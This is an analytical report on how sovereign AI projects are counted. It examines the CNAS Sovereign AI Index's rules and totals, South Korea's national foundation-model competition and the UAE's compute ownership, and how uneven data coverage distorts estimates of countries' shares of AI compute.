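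Many governments don't publish project budgets, so the Sovereign AI Index also uses documented routes by which public resources reach a project, along with signs of scale such as the number of chips or the size of the model. The index acknowledges that this is a different standard of evidence, but uses it because a strict budget test would exclude projects in countries that disclose little, and the results would then partly measure disclosure instead of AI activity.

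Poland's Helios supercomputer, for example, has no published budget, but its entry lists 440 Nvidia GH200 chips and 24 H100s. The University of Cape Town's African Compute Initiative has a reported grant of 71 million rand (about $4.2 million) but has not disclosed how many chips it will use. If its budget were also undisclosed, the researchers would have little evidence to judge it by, because the rule for undisclosed budgets has no numerical minimum.

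This looser rule improves the count of projects but not the investment totals. A project without a published budget adds nothing to its country's recorded investment, so countries that disclose little still look small in comparisons of investment.

The hosting rule requires chips to be in the country, or in the region if several countries share the programme. It does not require local ownership, so a cluster that the American company Oracle operates in Abu Dhabi qualifies. A model or dataset can be hosted abroad if public money goes directly to it and the sovereign purpose is explicit.

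The researchers also grade the evidence for each project. An A requires several official sources that confirm the main details, and a B requires one official source or several credible secondary ones. Projects that rely mainly on media reports, or lack important details, get a C. The researchers separately grade how well each project meets the three criteria, as "high", "medium" or "needs review". They exclude any project with a C or a "needs review" and decide the remaining cases individually. They don't publish the grades, so readers can't tell well-documented projects from doubtful ones.

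Entries also vary in size. One covers 112 AMD chips in Montpellier, while the Abu Dhabi entry covers more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. A programme that several countries share, such as OpenEuroLLM, gets one entry, but countries that host their own facilities within a wider programme get separate ones. State and provincial governments with independent projects also get their own entries.

### What the index found

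Infrastructure makes up 59% of the projects, models 32% and data 9%. CNAS describes these as shares of the 184 projects, with any project that spans two categories counted in both, but then they should add up to more than 100%. The roughly 63 model projects are also 34% of 184, not 32%. The figures would be consistent if the percentages were shares of about 197 category entries, with some projects counted twice.

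The Middle East and East Asia account for more than 80% of the disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. The ten largest investors account for about 90%, which leaves about 10% for nearly 60 other countries. Of all the countries in the index, 40% have only one project.

More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. At least half of the projects therefore depend on an American company in some way. Nvidia supplies chips to 45% of the infrastructure projects; ZDNet Korea's *UAE·일본 '소버린 AI' 투자 선두…한국은 7위* reported 52% from the first edition.

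That fall may not mean that governments are buying fewer American chips. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37%, but some of these projects have not disclosed their hardware. Spain's 1HealthAI, a planned supercomputer for health research, lists only Spanish and EU partners, and its entry doesn't specify any chips. An entry for a South Korean model lists only Korean partners, even though its developers trained it on Nvidia H200s. The methodology treats hardware suppliers as partners, so that entry should include Nvidia. Dependence is probably higher than the index shows.

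CNAS counts 21 projects that train models from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. The August commentary puts such projects at about 40% of all model projects, which would be about 25. The higher figure may include projects that both train a new model and adapt an existing one. The first edition had four of these. About two-thirds of the models trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters, and CNAS considers all of them far behind the frontier.

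Among the other projects, 25 disclose which existing model they adapted. Meta's Llama appears in 14 of these, the same number as in the first edition. Mistral's models and Google's Gemma tie for second place, followed by Alibaba's Qwen. Examples come from Consensus Drift:

| Base model | National or regional models |
|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, Indonesia's Sahabat-AI, Taiwan's TAIDE, Greece's Krikri, Chile's Latam-GPT |
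| Mistral or Mixtral (Mistral) | Danish Foundation Models, Bulgaria's BgGPT, Poland's PLLuM |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Singapore's SEA-LION, the UAE's K2-Think |
| None (trained from scratch) | Switzerland's Apertus, Spain's ALIA, Italy's Minerva, India's BharatGen, the EU's OpenEuroLLM |

Chinese models were almost absent before 2025 but now support projects in six countries. One is Kazakhstan, whose AlemLLM received direct technical support from the Chinese company 01.AI.

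Model projects are easier to verify than data centres because most developers publish the weights. Developers had already released weights for 37 of the 50 language-model projects in the first edition and had promised to release them for another six.

### Europe

The EU's main programme is a network of 19 AI Factories, which give companies and researchers computing time and technical support. They work through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), a body that buys supercomputers jointly with member states. Some of the machines, including the one for 1HealthAI, are still in development.

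Germany's JUPITER, EuroHPC's highest-ranked operational system, was fifth in the TOP500 in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). A second system of the same class, Alice Recoque, is due in 2027. The TOP500 relies on owners to submit results from a scientific computing test, so JUPITER is not necessarily the world's fifth-largest AI cluster.

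Switzerland trained Apertus from scratch, and the model is already in use. The canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the adapted version does this better than Meta's Llama Scout. OpenEuroLLM is an effort by several countries to train open models from scratch.

### India and Japan

India has 11 projects, the most of any country. It added four infrastructure programmes in the first half of 2026, including one of its largest AI clusters, and presented the models Sarvam and Param2 at a summit in Delhi in February. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) puts the national programme, the IndiaAI Mission, at 10,000 crore rupees, or about $1.14 billion. Chatham House gives $1.25 billion for India's strategy. The difference may come from rounding and exchange rates.

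Singh and Sengupta, of the consultancy Accenture, argue that India risks building its own computing infrastructure and models without gaining lasting control over them. They found no coordinated system for updating the models, correcting bias or monitoring their behaviour after release. In *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, Joshi (2026) likewise concludes from the experience of India and the UAE that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries.

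Sarvam and Param2 are two obvious models to check for Our World in Data's list of large-scale models, which has no Indian entry.

Japan has fewer projects than India but far more disclosed investment. The index lists its METI Cloud Program, named after the economy ministry, as an example of an infrastructure project. Japan is also trying to train frontier models from scratch. Its high rank depends on a few very large budgets, and the published totals don't show how much of that money the government has already spent.

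### Southeast Asia

Singapore's SEA-LION, which launched in late 2023, was the first project in the index to use Qwen. Thailand has since started two Qwen-based projects, while Indonesia's Sahabat-AI uses Llama. Vietnam's state-owned telecoms company Viettel has a pilot model for government administration, one of only three projects in the index's first edition that were clearly closed.

Cambodia and the Philippines entered the index in 2026, and the Malaysian state of Sarawak has its own project. South Korea's science ministry is leading a $10 million computing facility in Indonesia for members of the regional bloc ASEAN. This facility is hard to count by country because its lead government, site and users span several countries.

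### Latin America

Latam-GPT is a regional model led from Chile. Brazil's SoberanIA was closed at launch, so outsiders could not download the weights to check its size or origins. The Dominican Republic, Paraguay and Uruguay joined the index in 2026.

Stanford HAI counted only two AI models for the whole region. Searching for government projects may therefore reveal models that researchers don't find through papers and benchmarks.

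### Africa

The first compute projects the index records in sub-Saharan Africa are in Ghana and South Africa. The Cape Town initiative is in development and aims for about 100 users in its first year and 300 by its third. Its hardware will be in South Africa, but its funders are the British foreign ministry and a Canadian public research organisation.

Egypt and Uganda have projects that use Qwen. *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (Dhanani, 2026) reports that China, India and the Gulf states are expanding the technology they offer to the Global South, so African governments may soon have more suppliers to choose from.

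### Russia, Iran and the rest of the Middle East

Saudi Arabia is backing Humain, a company that plans to build data centres, cloud services and Arabic language models, through its sovereign wealth fund (Mint's *From India to China*). In another ranking, Counterpoint Research rated the Middle East the most mature region for sovereign language models in the first half of 2026, with the UAE in the lead (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Middle East Leads Global Sovereign AI Race, UAE Tops Counterpoint Index*).

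Israel, Iran and Russia are eligible for the index but harder to assess, because every entry needs a public source and all three have reasons to keep military and intelligence projects secret. Stanford HAI found that Israel specialises in security and defence applications, so a count of openly funded civilian projects could miss much of its state-backed work.

The main difficulty in Russia is classification. The state owns a majority of Sberbank, which develops the GigaChat models. The index counts investment by state-owned companies as government support, so GigaChat could qualify if it has an explicit sovereign purpose. It could also appear in a list of commercial developers, so a combined census would have to avoid counting it twice.

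*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) profiles Russia and Israel but not Iran. It compares each country's position in the AI supply chain with the positions mentioned in its official policies. This can reveal capabilities that a government leaves out of its strategy, which a search of official announcements would miss. A thorough search would also need researchers who read Russian, Persian and Hebrew.

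### What the entry rules leave out

CNAS left out the United States and China because it wanted to track activity beyond the two leaders, though it may add them later.

The rules also exclude private companies without a qualifying state role, even if they are important to a country's AI capacity. In March 2025 Cassava Technologies, whose founder is Zimbabwean, announced what it described as Africa's first "AI factory", in partnership with Nvidia. The index's first compute projects in sub-Saharan Africa came a year later and had government support. Several national projects are built on Mistral's models, but Mistral's own work would need a separate qualifying government contribution to enter the index.

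The index includes some military work, such as a French defence programme and a Ukrainian defence data platform. It can't include secret programmes, because they have no public sources for the researchers to grade.

The researchers also acknowledge that they may miss projects without documents in English or an easily translated language. Ten countries, all with low or middle incomes, entered the index for the first time in early 2026. Some of that increase could therefore come from better searching rather than new projects.

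### Announced money and spent money

The investment totals combine funding that governments have announced, contracted, budgeted or paid out. According to CNAS, its sources don't consistently distinguish these stages, so the totals don't directly measure money spent. The index's main text nevertheless refers to "actual sovereign AI spending".

The EU's planned AI gigafactories show how far announced funding can exceed committed funding. The European Commission hopes to support up to seven of them, and they would be much bigger than the existing AI Factories. It opened bidding on 30 July 2026 with a headline figure of €30 billion, but *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) reported that only about €1 billion was committed.

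The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* gives the limits on EU funding for each project. In phase one, up to four projects can each receive €100 million and up to three others can each receive €200 million, for a total of €1 billion. In phase two, the limits are €400 million and €800 million, adding another €4 billion. National governments would match the EU's share.

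| Source of the €30 billion | Amount | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Private investors | At least €20 billion | Expected from the winning bidders |
| National governments | Up to €5 billion | Planned for joint purchases of computing time |
| EU, phase two | Up to €4 billion | Depends on the 2028–2034 EU budget |
| EU, phase one | Up to €1 billion | Committed, but no projects selected |

The firm EU commitment is therefore about 3% of the headline figure. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* relays another outlet's interviews with bidders and says that construction had not begun nearly two years after the first announcement. Public money would cover 34% of the cost of AI chips but none of the buildings, electricity or staff, so its share of a project's total cost would be smaller. Bidders also doubted that enough companies would rent the facilities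 to train models.

e15's *Evropský sen o AI gigatovárnách vázne. Česko zapojuje silné zbraně* reports that planned public support for the EU's AI gigafactories fell from €20 billion to €10 billion and that the call opened more than half a year late. Bidding was due to close on 12 November 2026. By mid-November the deadlines were 3 December for large sites and 4 February 2027 for medium-sized ones, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*. The Commission then extended the deadline for large sites to 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*.

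Even a completed facility may not result from public spending. A Czech bidder is already building a data centre near Prague and plans to operate it whether or not it wins EU support. If it wins, an index that credited the whole site to the EU programme would overstate how much capacity public money had added.

Signed contracts are better evidence of government commitment than announcements. Stanford HAI found about $3.7 billion in European public contracts for AI between 2013 and 2024, while the gigafactory plan alone would provide up to €10 billion. The contract figure understates past support because it leaves out grants, but the comparison shows how much one announcement could change a country's or region's apparent position.

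A listed budget can also cover more than the project it is listed for. The index gives $3.54 billion for the Abu Dhabi cluster, which is the dollar value of 13 billion dirhams. Mint reports the size of Abu Dhabi's entire AI strategy as $13 billion, probably mistaking dirhams for dollars. The index may therefore have assigned the whole strategy's budget to one cluster. By contrast, it lists only the $4.2 million grant for Cape Town, not the $78.1 million partnership behind it.

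### State-backed programmes in the United States and China

Stanford HAI's count of AI supercomputers with public or mixed public-private ownership includes both countries and uses Epoch AI's data on GPU clusters. The figures are cumulative from 2010 to 2025 and exclude planned systems.

| Region | State-backed clusters |
|---|---|
| China | 85 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 44 |
| North America | 41 |
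| East Asia and the Pacific, excluding China | 27 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 8 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 3 |
| South Asia | 2 |

China and North America have 126 of the 210 clusters, or 60%. Not all of these would qualify for the Sovereign AI Index, because many may predate December 2022 and some of the North American ones may be Canadian. But 85 Chinese projects would equal almost half of the index's current total. The Middle East and North Africa has only three clusters despite its large share of disclosed investment, although Epoch AI's data are incomplete and a few clusters can be very large.

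In the United States, a full count would probably include the National AI Research Resource, a federal programme that provides computing infrastructure for research. Another candidate is the Genesis Mission, launched by presidential order in November 2025, which directs the Department of Energy to use AI to speed up scientific discovery. New York's Empire AI consortium could have its own entry, since the index counts state and provincial projects.

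The US government awarded about $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, while private investment reached $285.9 billion in 2025 alone. Only part of the public money would count towards the index, because it excludes routine purchases of commercial services and most research grants.

China's state-backed research institutes, such as the Beijing Academy of AI and Peng Cheng Laboratory, would be strong candidates, as would computing centres that cities and provinces fund for themselves. Support that does not directly fund infrastructure, a model or a dataset would not qualify, such as the free housing and reduced rent that Chatham House says Shenzhen offers AI professionals.

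Z.ai would be a borderline case. It has received more than $1.4 billion in state-backed funding, Mint reported, citing Reuters. That could count as government support, but Z.ai's models would also need an explicit national purpose.

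## Two sovereign programmes in detail, South Korea and the UAE

Z.ai is hard to classify because a company can take state money without building a state model. The models that South Korea's government calls sovereign are similarly hard to classify because companies pay much of their cost. Compute in the United Arab Emirates is harder to attribute because American companies own or operate much of the hardware.

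### South Korea's competition

South Korea is one of the few places where CNAS found working programmes for compute, models and data. The best known is a competition that the science ministry launched in June 2025 to build a general-purpose Korean model that performs about 95% as well as the world's best. The ministry chose five consortia that August and turned down two large technology companies, Kakao and KT, according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025). DigitalToday reported that a sixth team, led by the start-up Motif Technologies, joined for the second round.

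| Team leader | Some of its partners | Entry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research | LG Uplus, FuriosaAI | K-EXAONE | In the last three |
| SK Telecom | Krafton, 42dot, Rebellions | A.X K1, then A.X K2 | In the last three |
| Upstage | Nota, Lablup, Flitto | Solar Open, then Solar Open 2 | In the last three |
| Naver Cloud | Twelve Labs (US), universities | A model for text, images and sound | Out, January 2026 |
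| NC AI | Lotte Innovate, universities | A planned 200-billion-parameter model | Out, January 2026 |
| Motif Technologies | Not listed here | Motif 3 | Out, August 2026 |

The original five teams shared 200 billion won (about $150 million) of support for chips, data and staff. The Asia Business Daily's *Only the Top 2 Will Survive* put the cost of renting 1,000 GPUs for one team at 31 billion won for the second half of 2025. Each team would also get 2.8 billion won to build its own datasets, and the government would buy another 10 billion won of data for general use. Only Upstage asked for help with recruiting.

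The Asia Business Daily (2026) reported that the ministry allotted 40 points to benchmarks, 35 to expert assessment and 25 to user feedback in the first evaluation. LG came first with 90.2 points, the sum of the three scores reported in KBS World's *Chính phủ Hàn Quốc công bố ba nhóm tiếp tục phát triển*. The ministry had planned to remove one team but removed two: NC AI, which had scored poorly on performance, and Naver Cloud, which had passed the technical test but failed on originality.

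Motif was eliminated in the second round even though it scored highest on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several AI tests. 서 (2026), in *모티프 'Motif 3', 독파모 글로벌 평가 '1위'...업스테이지·SK텔레콤 2·3위*, reported scores of 47 for Motif, 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. But the index was worth only 25 of the 100 points. Han (2026), in *Second Round of Dokpamo*, calculated that Motif's 47 became 11.75 points, and the same conversion gives Upstage 9.25. Motif's 2.5-point lead did not make up for its weak user ratings, and it finished last with 65.8 points.

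LG finished third, with the lowest benchmark result of the four but the best ratings from experts and the public, according to *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중* (이, 2026). The competition is therefore a poor basis for a list of capable developers, because counting only the surviving teams would leave out the team with the highest independent test score.

### Whose parameters, whose design, whose data

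The ministry objected to Naver Cloud's use of foreign technology, but news outlets described that use differently. According to The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project*, the ministry said that Naver Cloud had fine-tuned existing overseas models. KBS World reported that the company had directly used part of an Alibaba model.

The public dispute concerned the vision encoder in Naver Cloud's model, which turns images into a form that the language model can process. Using another developer's encoder is closer to borrowing one component than to fine-tuning, which starts with somebody else's complete set of parameters. A model with one borrowed component can still have a core that its developer trained alone. Naver Cloud replied that it had chosen a proven encoder for compatibility and had built the core model itself. After the ruling, it said it was not considering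 an objection or a new application, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026) reported.

Two of the surviving teams had faced accusations as well. The head of Sionic AI, another Korean start-up, alleged that Upstage had derived Solar Open from a Z.ai model, because some of the models' parameters looked alike. Upstage showed its training records to outside experts, and the Sionic AI head apologised. Other critics pointed to DeepSeek code in SK Telecom's A.X K1. The company answered that this was code for running the model and that it had trained the parameters from scratch.

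The project's guidelines required eligible models to be designed and pre-trained domestically, according to *LG, SK, Upstage shortlisted for Korea's sovereign AI model* from Finejin, a little-known outlet. A model that meets this rule can still draw heavily on foreign work.

In *A.X K1 Technical Report* (Cheon, Cho, Choi and colleagues, 2026), SK Telecom's researchers acknowledge that they adopted several published design features, including a memory-saving method from DeepSeek. Copying a design is common and transfers no learned parameters. The researchers also used open-source models to write some of A.X K1's training text, which comparing the models' parameters would not reveal. SK Telecom took most of the English web text for its next model from a collection published by Nvidia, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

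Upstage's Solar Open 2 does not meet a strict definition of "trained from scratch", which requires all parameters to be newly initialised. Upstage reports in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) that it copied about 2.3% of the model's starting parameters, nearly 6 billion of 250 billion, from Solar Open 1. Because Solar Open 1 is Upstage's own earlier model, the reuse does not make Solar Open 2 any less Korean. Anyone attributing a model to a country needs to know where its reused parameters came from as well as how many there are.

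### How much compute A.X K1 took

SK Telecom published enough about A.X K1 for two independent estimates of its training compute. The model has 519 billion parameters but uses 33 billion for each token, and SK Telecom trained it on about 10 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The three training stages that Cheon and colleagues describe add up to only 9.26 trillion tokens, which would lower the total to 1.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

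The number of chips, their speed and the training time set an upper limit on the computation used in training. SK Telecom began on 1,024 Nvidia H200s, expanded to 1,536 after several days and trained for about 73 days in all. Its researchers measured a top speed of 302 trillion operations per second on each chip.

| Basis | Calculation | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens | 6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
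| Original plan | 1,024 chips for 75 days at 384 trillion operations per second | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Hardware limit | 1,536 chips for 73 days at 302 trillion operations per second | 2.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

The estimates are compatible. To reach 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the chips had to average about two-thirds of the best measured speed, which leaves room for interruptions and for slower settings early in the run. That average is about a fifth of an H200's rated 16-bit speed, while DeepSeek's figures for V3 imply a third. If SK Telecom had claimed 15 trillion tokens, the claim would have looked doubtful because the total compute would have slightly exceeded the hardware limit.

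SK Telecom's researchers had originally planned on 384 trillion operations per second from each chip. When they got less, they increased the number of chips by half to stay on schedule.

A.X K1's training compute is therefore about 20 times the threshold for Epoch AI's list of large-scale models, but only a fifth of the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The same 1,536 chips would have needed about 250 days at their best measured speed to reach the EU threshold. A sovereign model can be the largest its country has announced and still be missing from a register based on compute.

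A.X K1's successor, A.X K2, probably took less compute to train, although it has a third more parameters (688 billion). Like A.X K1, it uses 33 billion of them for each token. SK Telecom trained it on about 8.5 trillion tokens, which works out to about 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The company planned to use 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips for about 70 days, so each chip had to average about 540 trillion operations per second, roughly a quarter of its rated 16-bit speed. A ranking by training compute would probably put A.X K2 below A.X K1, even though SK Telecom reports that A.X K2 scores more than 30 percentage points higher on some benchmarks.

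### What the state contributed

CNAS lists A.X K1 as a sovereign model with an undisclosed public-private budget. The model's developers acknowledge two government grants, one from the project and one from its data programme. But DigitalToday reported that SK Telecom said it had used only GPUs it procured itself, without government support.

SK Telecom may have rented the H200s it "procured" rather than bought them. Cheon and colleagues discuss managed cloud services when they explain why their network limited the training, and they give Amazon's networking system as an example. If the chips were Amazon's, a count by ownership would credit them to an American company, even though the model is Korean and the project was meant to reduce dependence on foreign technology.

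If the government's rental budget of 31 billion won paid for 1,000 GPUs for six months, renting 1,536 GPUs for 73 days at the same rate would cost about 19 billion won, or $14 million. This estimate is rough because the budgeted price may have been for a different chip, but it is nearly seven times the 2.8 billion won that each team could get for its own datasets. State backing for A.X K1 seems to have consisted mainly of grants, data and official status, while the company paid for computing power, the most expensive input.

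SK Telecom and Naver Cloud had also won a separate tender to supply GPUs to the project, so the government lent chips to the other three teams and planned to offer them to these two only from the second half of 2026. SK Telecom's *SKT's Haein Gains Momentum as a Core Driver of Korea's AI Strategy* (2026) confirms that the project was using Haein, the company's B200 cluster. SK Telecom was thus a grant recipient, a competitor and a supplier to its rivals. Anyone who added the project's rented chips to SK Telecom's own fleet could count the same hardware twice.

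### A larger programme alongside the first

The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026) reported that the ministry would select the competition's two finalists in February 2027 and start a separate frontier AI programme in March. The new programme's proposed budget is 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion), more than 20 times the original support for all five teams.

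*국가대표 AI ‘투트랙’ 재편…프런티어 AI에 4.7조 출자 추진* (조, 2026) reports a plan to spend 3.9 trillion won on 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs, 800 billion won on training data and 25 billion won on attracting 20 leading researchers from abroad. Under the earlier plan, each finalist would have received 1,000 GPUs.

Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks* reported that ministry officials said a project on a different scale was necessary because the gap with the leaders had widened since Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared in April 2026. Critics asked how the new programme differed from one that already aimed for 95% of frontier performance. The National Assembly still had to review the 4.7 trillion won budget, so a census should record it as a proposal.

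South Korea's models are still far from the original target in independent tests. ITHome's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能，实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分* reported scores from the Artificial Analysis index on 2 December 2026. Upstage's Solar Pro 4 had 14 points, A.X K2 had 9 and LG's K-EXAONE had 8, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 66. A.X K2 had scored 35 in August, before Artificial Analysis changed the test. A capability threshold of 30 points, for example, would have included the same model in August and excluded it in December.

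LG's own results are more favourable. In November it reported that K-EXAONE 2.5 beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by one or two points on three of four agent tests, and lost to Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on three of four. As 이 points out, LG did the testing itself, and V4.1 Flash is one of DeepSeek's lighter models.

### Who is who in Abu Dhabi

Most Emirati AI work on this scale takes place in Abu Dhabi, the UAE's capital and largest emirate. A small group of institutions with overlapping leadership and shareholders carries it out:

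- G42 is a technology group that builds data centres and, through its subsidiary Core42, runs cloud services. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. Microsoft bought a minority stake for $1.5 billion in 2024.
- MGX is an investment company. G42 and the state investor Mubadala were its founding partners in 2024, and it has bought shares in OpenAI and xAI.
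- The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) is a government research institute that develops the Falcon models.
- The Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI (MBZUAI) is a graduate university that develops the K2 models.
- Stargate UAE is a data-centre project, and so belongs in a list of sites and not of developers.

Investment belongs in a separate column, as MGX's stake in OpenAI shows. The stake gives Abu Dhabi a financial interest in a frontier developer, but OpenAI still controls the models and chips. Counting those chips as sovereign compute would make the UAE appear to have a large share of an American company's capacity.

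The country's models have mixed origins, sometimes under the same name.

| Model | Developer | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B (2023) | TII | From scratch |
| Jais 13B (2023) | G42's Inception, MBZUAI and the US company Cerebras | From scratch |
| Jais-adapted 70B (2024) | G42's Inception | Meta's Llama 2 |
| K2 Think (2025) | MBZUAI | Alibaba's Qwen2.5 |
| K2 Think V2 (2026) | MBZUAI | MBZUAI's own K2-V2, trained from scratch |

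A label such as "K2 Think: based on Qwen" was therefore correct for the first version but not the second, so a dataset needs a separate record for each version.

TII trained Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, nearly twice the total for A.X K1. It used up to 4,096 Nvidia A100s on Amazon's cloud. Jais 13B was trained on a Cerebras supercomputer in California. Both models are Emirati if counted by developer, but neither is evidence of how much compute the UAE had within its borders.

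### Owners, operators and users of the UAE's chips

The difficulty is greater for hardware inside the country. CNAS lists the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, the cluster that Oracle operates, as already running. Its roughly 4,000 Blackwell GPUs equal about 10,000 H100e, based on the rated speed of a GB200. The emirate's Department of Government Enablement is the lead sponsor and "government owner", and Core42 and G42 provide the underlying infrastructure. The cluster is intended for government bodies and companies in regulated industries.

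This compute is Emirati by location and use. Who owns it is less certain, because a government can own a project while Oracle owns the servers. US authorities may also have a legal claim over it because the operator is American, even though the stated purpose is to keep sensitive government data inside the emirate.

When the partners in Stargate UAE announced the project in May 2025, they planned for G42 to build a 1 GW cluster and for OpenAI and Oracle to operate it. The cluster would be the first part of a 5 GW campus from which American cloud companies could serve customers across the region. If OpenAI trained a model there, the compute would count as Emirati by location and American by user. It would also count as Emirati by owner if G42 kept the hardware.

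Announced capacity is a poor guide to how many chips have been delivered. The partners planned to open the first 200 MW in 2026. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, or roughly 90,000 H100e. That is less than 0.5% of the 20 million H100e that Epoch AI's old cluster dataset listed for a planned campus in Abu Dhabi. The authorisation only limits purchases and doesn't show how many chips arrived.

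Microsoft gave a firmer figure for its own data centres in the UAE, saying in November 2025 that it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s (about 6,800 H100e) and had licences to ship another 60,400 A100 equivalents. These chips add to the total located in the UAE, but including them in a sovereign programme would be misleading because they belong to an American company that sells access to its cloud customers.

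### The $3.54 billion entry

The budget that CNAS lists for the Abu Dhabi cloud works out to about $885,000 per GPU for 4,000 GPUs. South Korea's proposal budgets 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 newer chips, or roughly $290,000 each. At the South Korean price, 4,000 chips would cost about $1.2 billion, a third of the budget listed for Abu Dhabi.

The cloud project's figure matches the AED 13 billion budget of Abu Dhabi's government digital strategy for 2025 to 2027. The same department leads both, and both aim for an "AI-native" government by 2027. The strategy also pays for automating public services, unifying government software and training staff.

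The evidence is circumstantial, but it makes a coincidence very unlikely. The cloud's cost is harder to establish. The strategy includes some spending on sovereign cloud services, so removing the entire $3.54 billion would understate the project's cost. If the true cost was near $1.2 billion, the UAE's disclosed total is about $2.4 billion too high.

An error of that size is larger than most countries' whole programmes, since CNAS says that disclosed totals outside the top group rarely exceed a few hundred million dollars. Correcting it would lower the UAE's share and raise every other country's, including Japan's. The UAE might lose its place at the top, depending on how much of its total comes from other projects, which can't be worked out from the shares CNAS reports. Its total could fall by several billion dollars and still be far above most countries' totals.

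South Korea's position could change just as abruptly. It ranked seventh by investment in the index's first edition, and its proposed $3.5 billion frontier programme is worth almost exactly as much as the Abu Dhabi entry. Because the index accepts announced funding, CNAS could add the programme before the government buys any chips.

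## How omissions change conclusions about compute and capability

One misassigned budget may have put the UAE ahead of Japan in the investment figures. Errors in the other counts can also change conclusions, though some conclusions are much more sensitive to such errors than others. The table compares the main counts on the five tests for a partial count.

| Count | Defined unit | Entry rule | Region rule | Graded evidence | Measured undercount |
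|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's notable models | One model | Partly; staff can add models on their own judgement | Author's institution; joint models can count more than once | Yes | No |
| New York's register | One developer | Yes | Principal place of business | No; developers' own statements | No |
| China's service filings | One model or service | Partly; "could influence opinion" is vague | Company's province | No | No |
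| GPU Clusters | One campus | Yes | Location of the site | Yes | Yes; 10–20% covered |
| *AI Chip Owners* | Chips, by owner | Partly; many owners are grouped as "Other" | Owner's base; China is one group | Yes | Partly; separate estimate of smuggling |
| *AI Chip Users* | One developer | No; five chosen developers | All American | Yes | No |
| ChinaTalk's total for China | H100e, by source | Partly | Chips that Chinese companies own or rent | Yes | Partly; allowance for unreported projects |
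| Sovereign AI Index | One project of any size | Yes | Host country or region | Yes, but unpublished | No |

Most of the sources define the unit they count and explain how they assign it to a country. Only GPU Clusters estimates what share of the world total it covers, and China was the only country whose total it could check.

### How uneven coverage distorts shares

Suppose the United States has 80% of the world's AI compute, China has 14% and everyone else has 6%. A dataset covers 20% of the compute in the United States, 10% in China and 20% elsewhere. Each region's observed share is its true share times its coverage, divided by the sum of those products:

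observed share = (true share × coverage) ÷ (sum of true share × coverage for all regions)

| Region | True share | Coverage | True share × coverage | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | 20% | 16.0% | 86% |
| China | 14% | 10% | 1.4% | 7.5% |
| Everyone else | 6% | 20% | 1.2% | 6.5% |
| Total | 100% | | 18.6% | 100% |

The dataset covers 18.6% of the world's compute, close to the top of the range for GPU Clusters, but China's share appears to be about half its true size. This doubles America's apparent lead over China, from 5.7 to one to 11.4 to one. The share held by other countries looks slightly larger than it is, even though the dataset covers them no better than it covers America, because the shares must add up to 100%.

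Only relative coverage affects the shares. With coverage of 2%, 1% and 2%, the observed shares would be the same. A larger dataset therefore gives more accurate shares only if its coverage is more even. Dividing each observed share by its region's coverage rate and rescaling the results to 100% would correct the error, but compilers rarely know these rates.

### Why the gaps aren't random

Developers and chip buyers have the strongest reasons to hide their most valuable or legally risky work. The data behind AI counts are therefore what statisticians call "missing not at random", meaning that an entry's chance of being missing depends on the value it would have had. If every chip were equally likely to be in the dataset, coverage would be similar everywhere and the shares would be roughly right.

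Commercial interests affect what companies reveal about both their models and their chips. Epoch AI notes that leading closed developers sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Google had little to gain from publicising its TPU clusters, and GPU Clusters includes under 3% of its TPUs.

Other hardware goes uncounted because disclosing it would carry legal risk. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites an estimate that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made over 2 million processor dies for Huawei's Ascend 910B after US export controls began. The customer was officially another Chinese company, Sophgo, but reverse engineering showed that the chips matched Huawei's. TSMC maintains that it complied with the rules. An analyst who estimated Huawei's supply from Chinese factories alone would have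 missed all of these dies.

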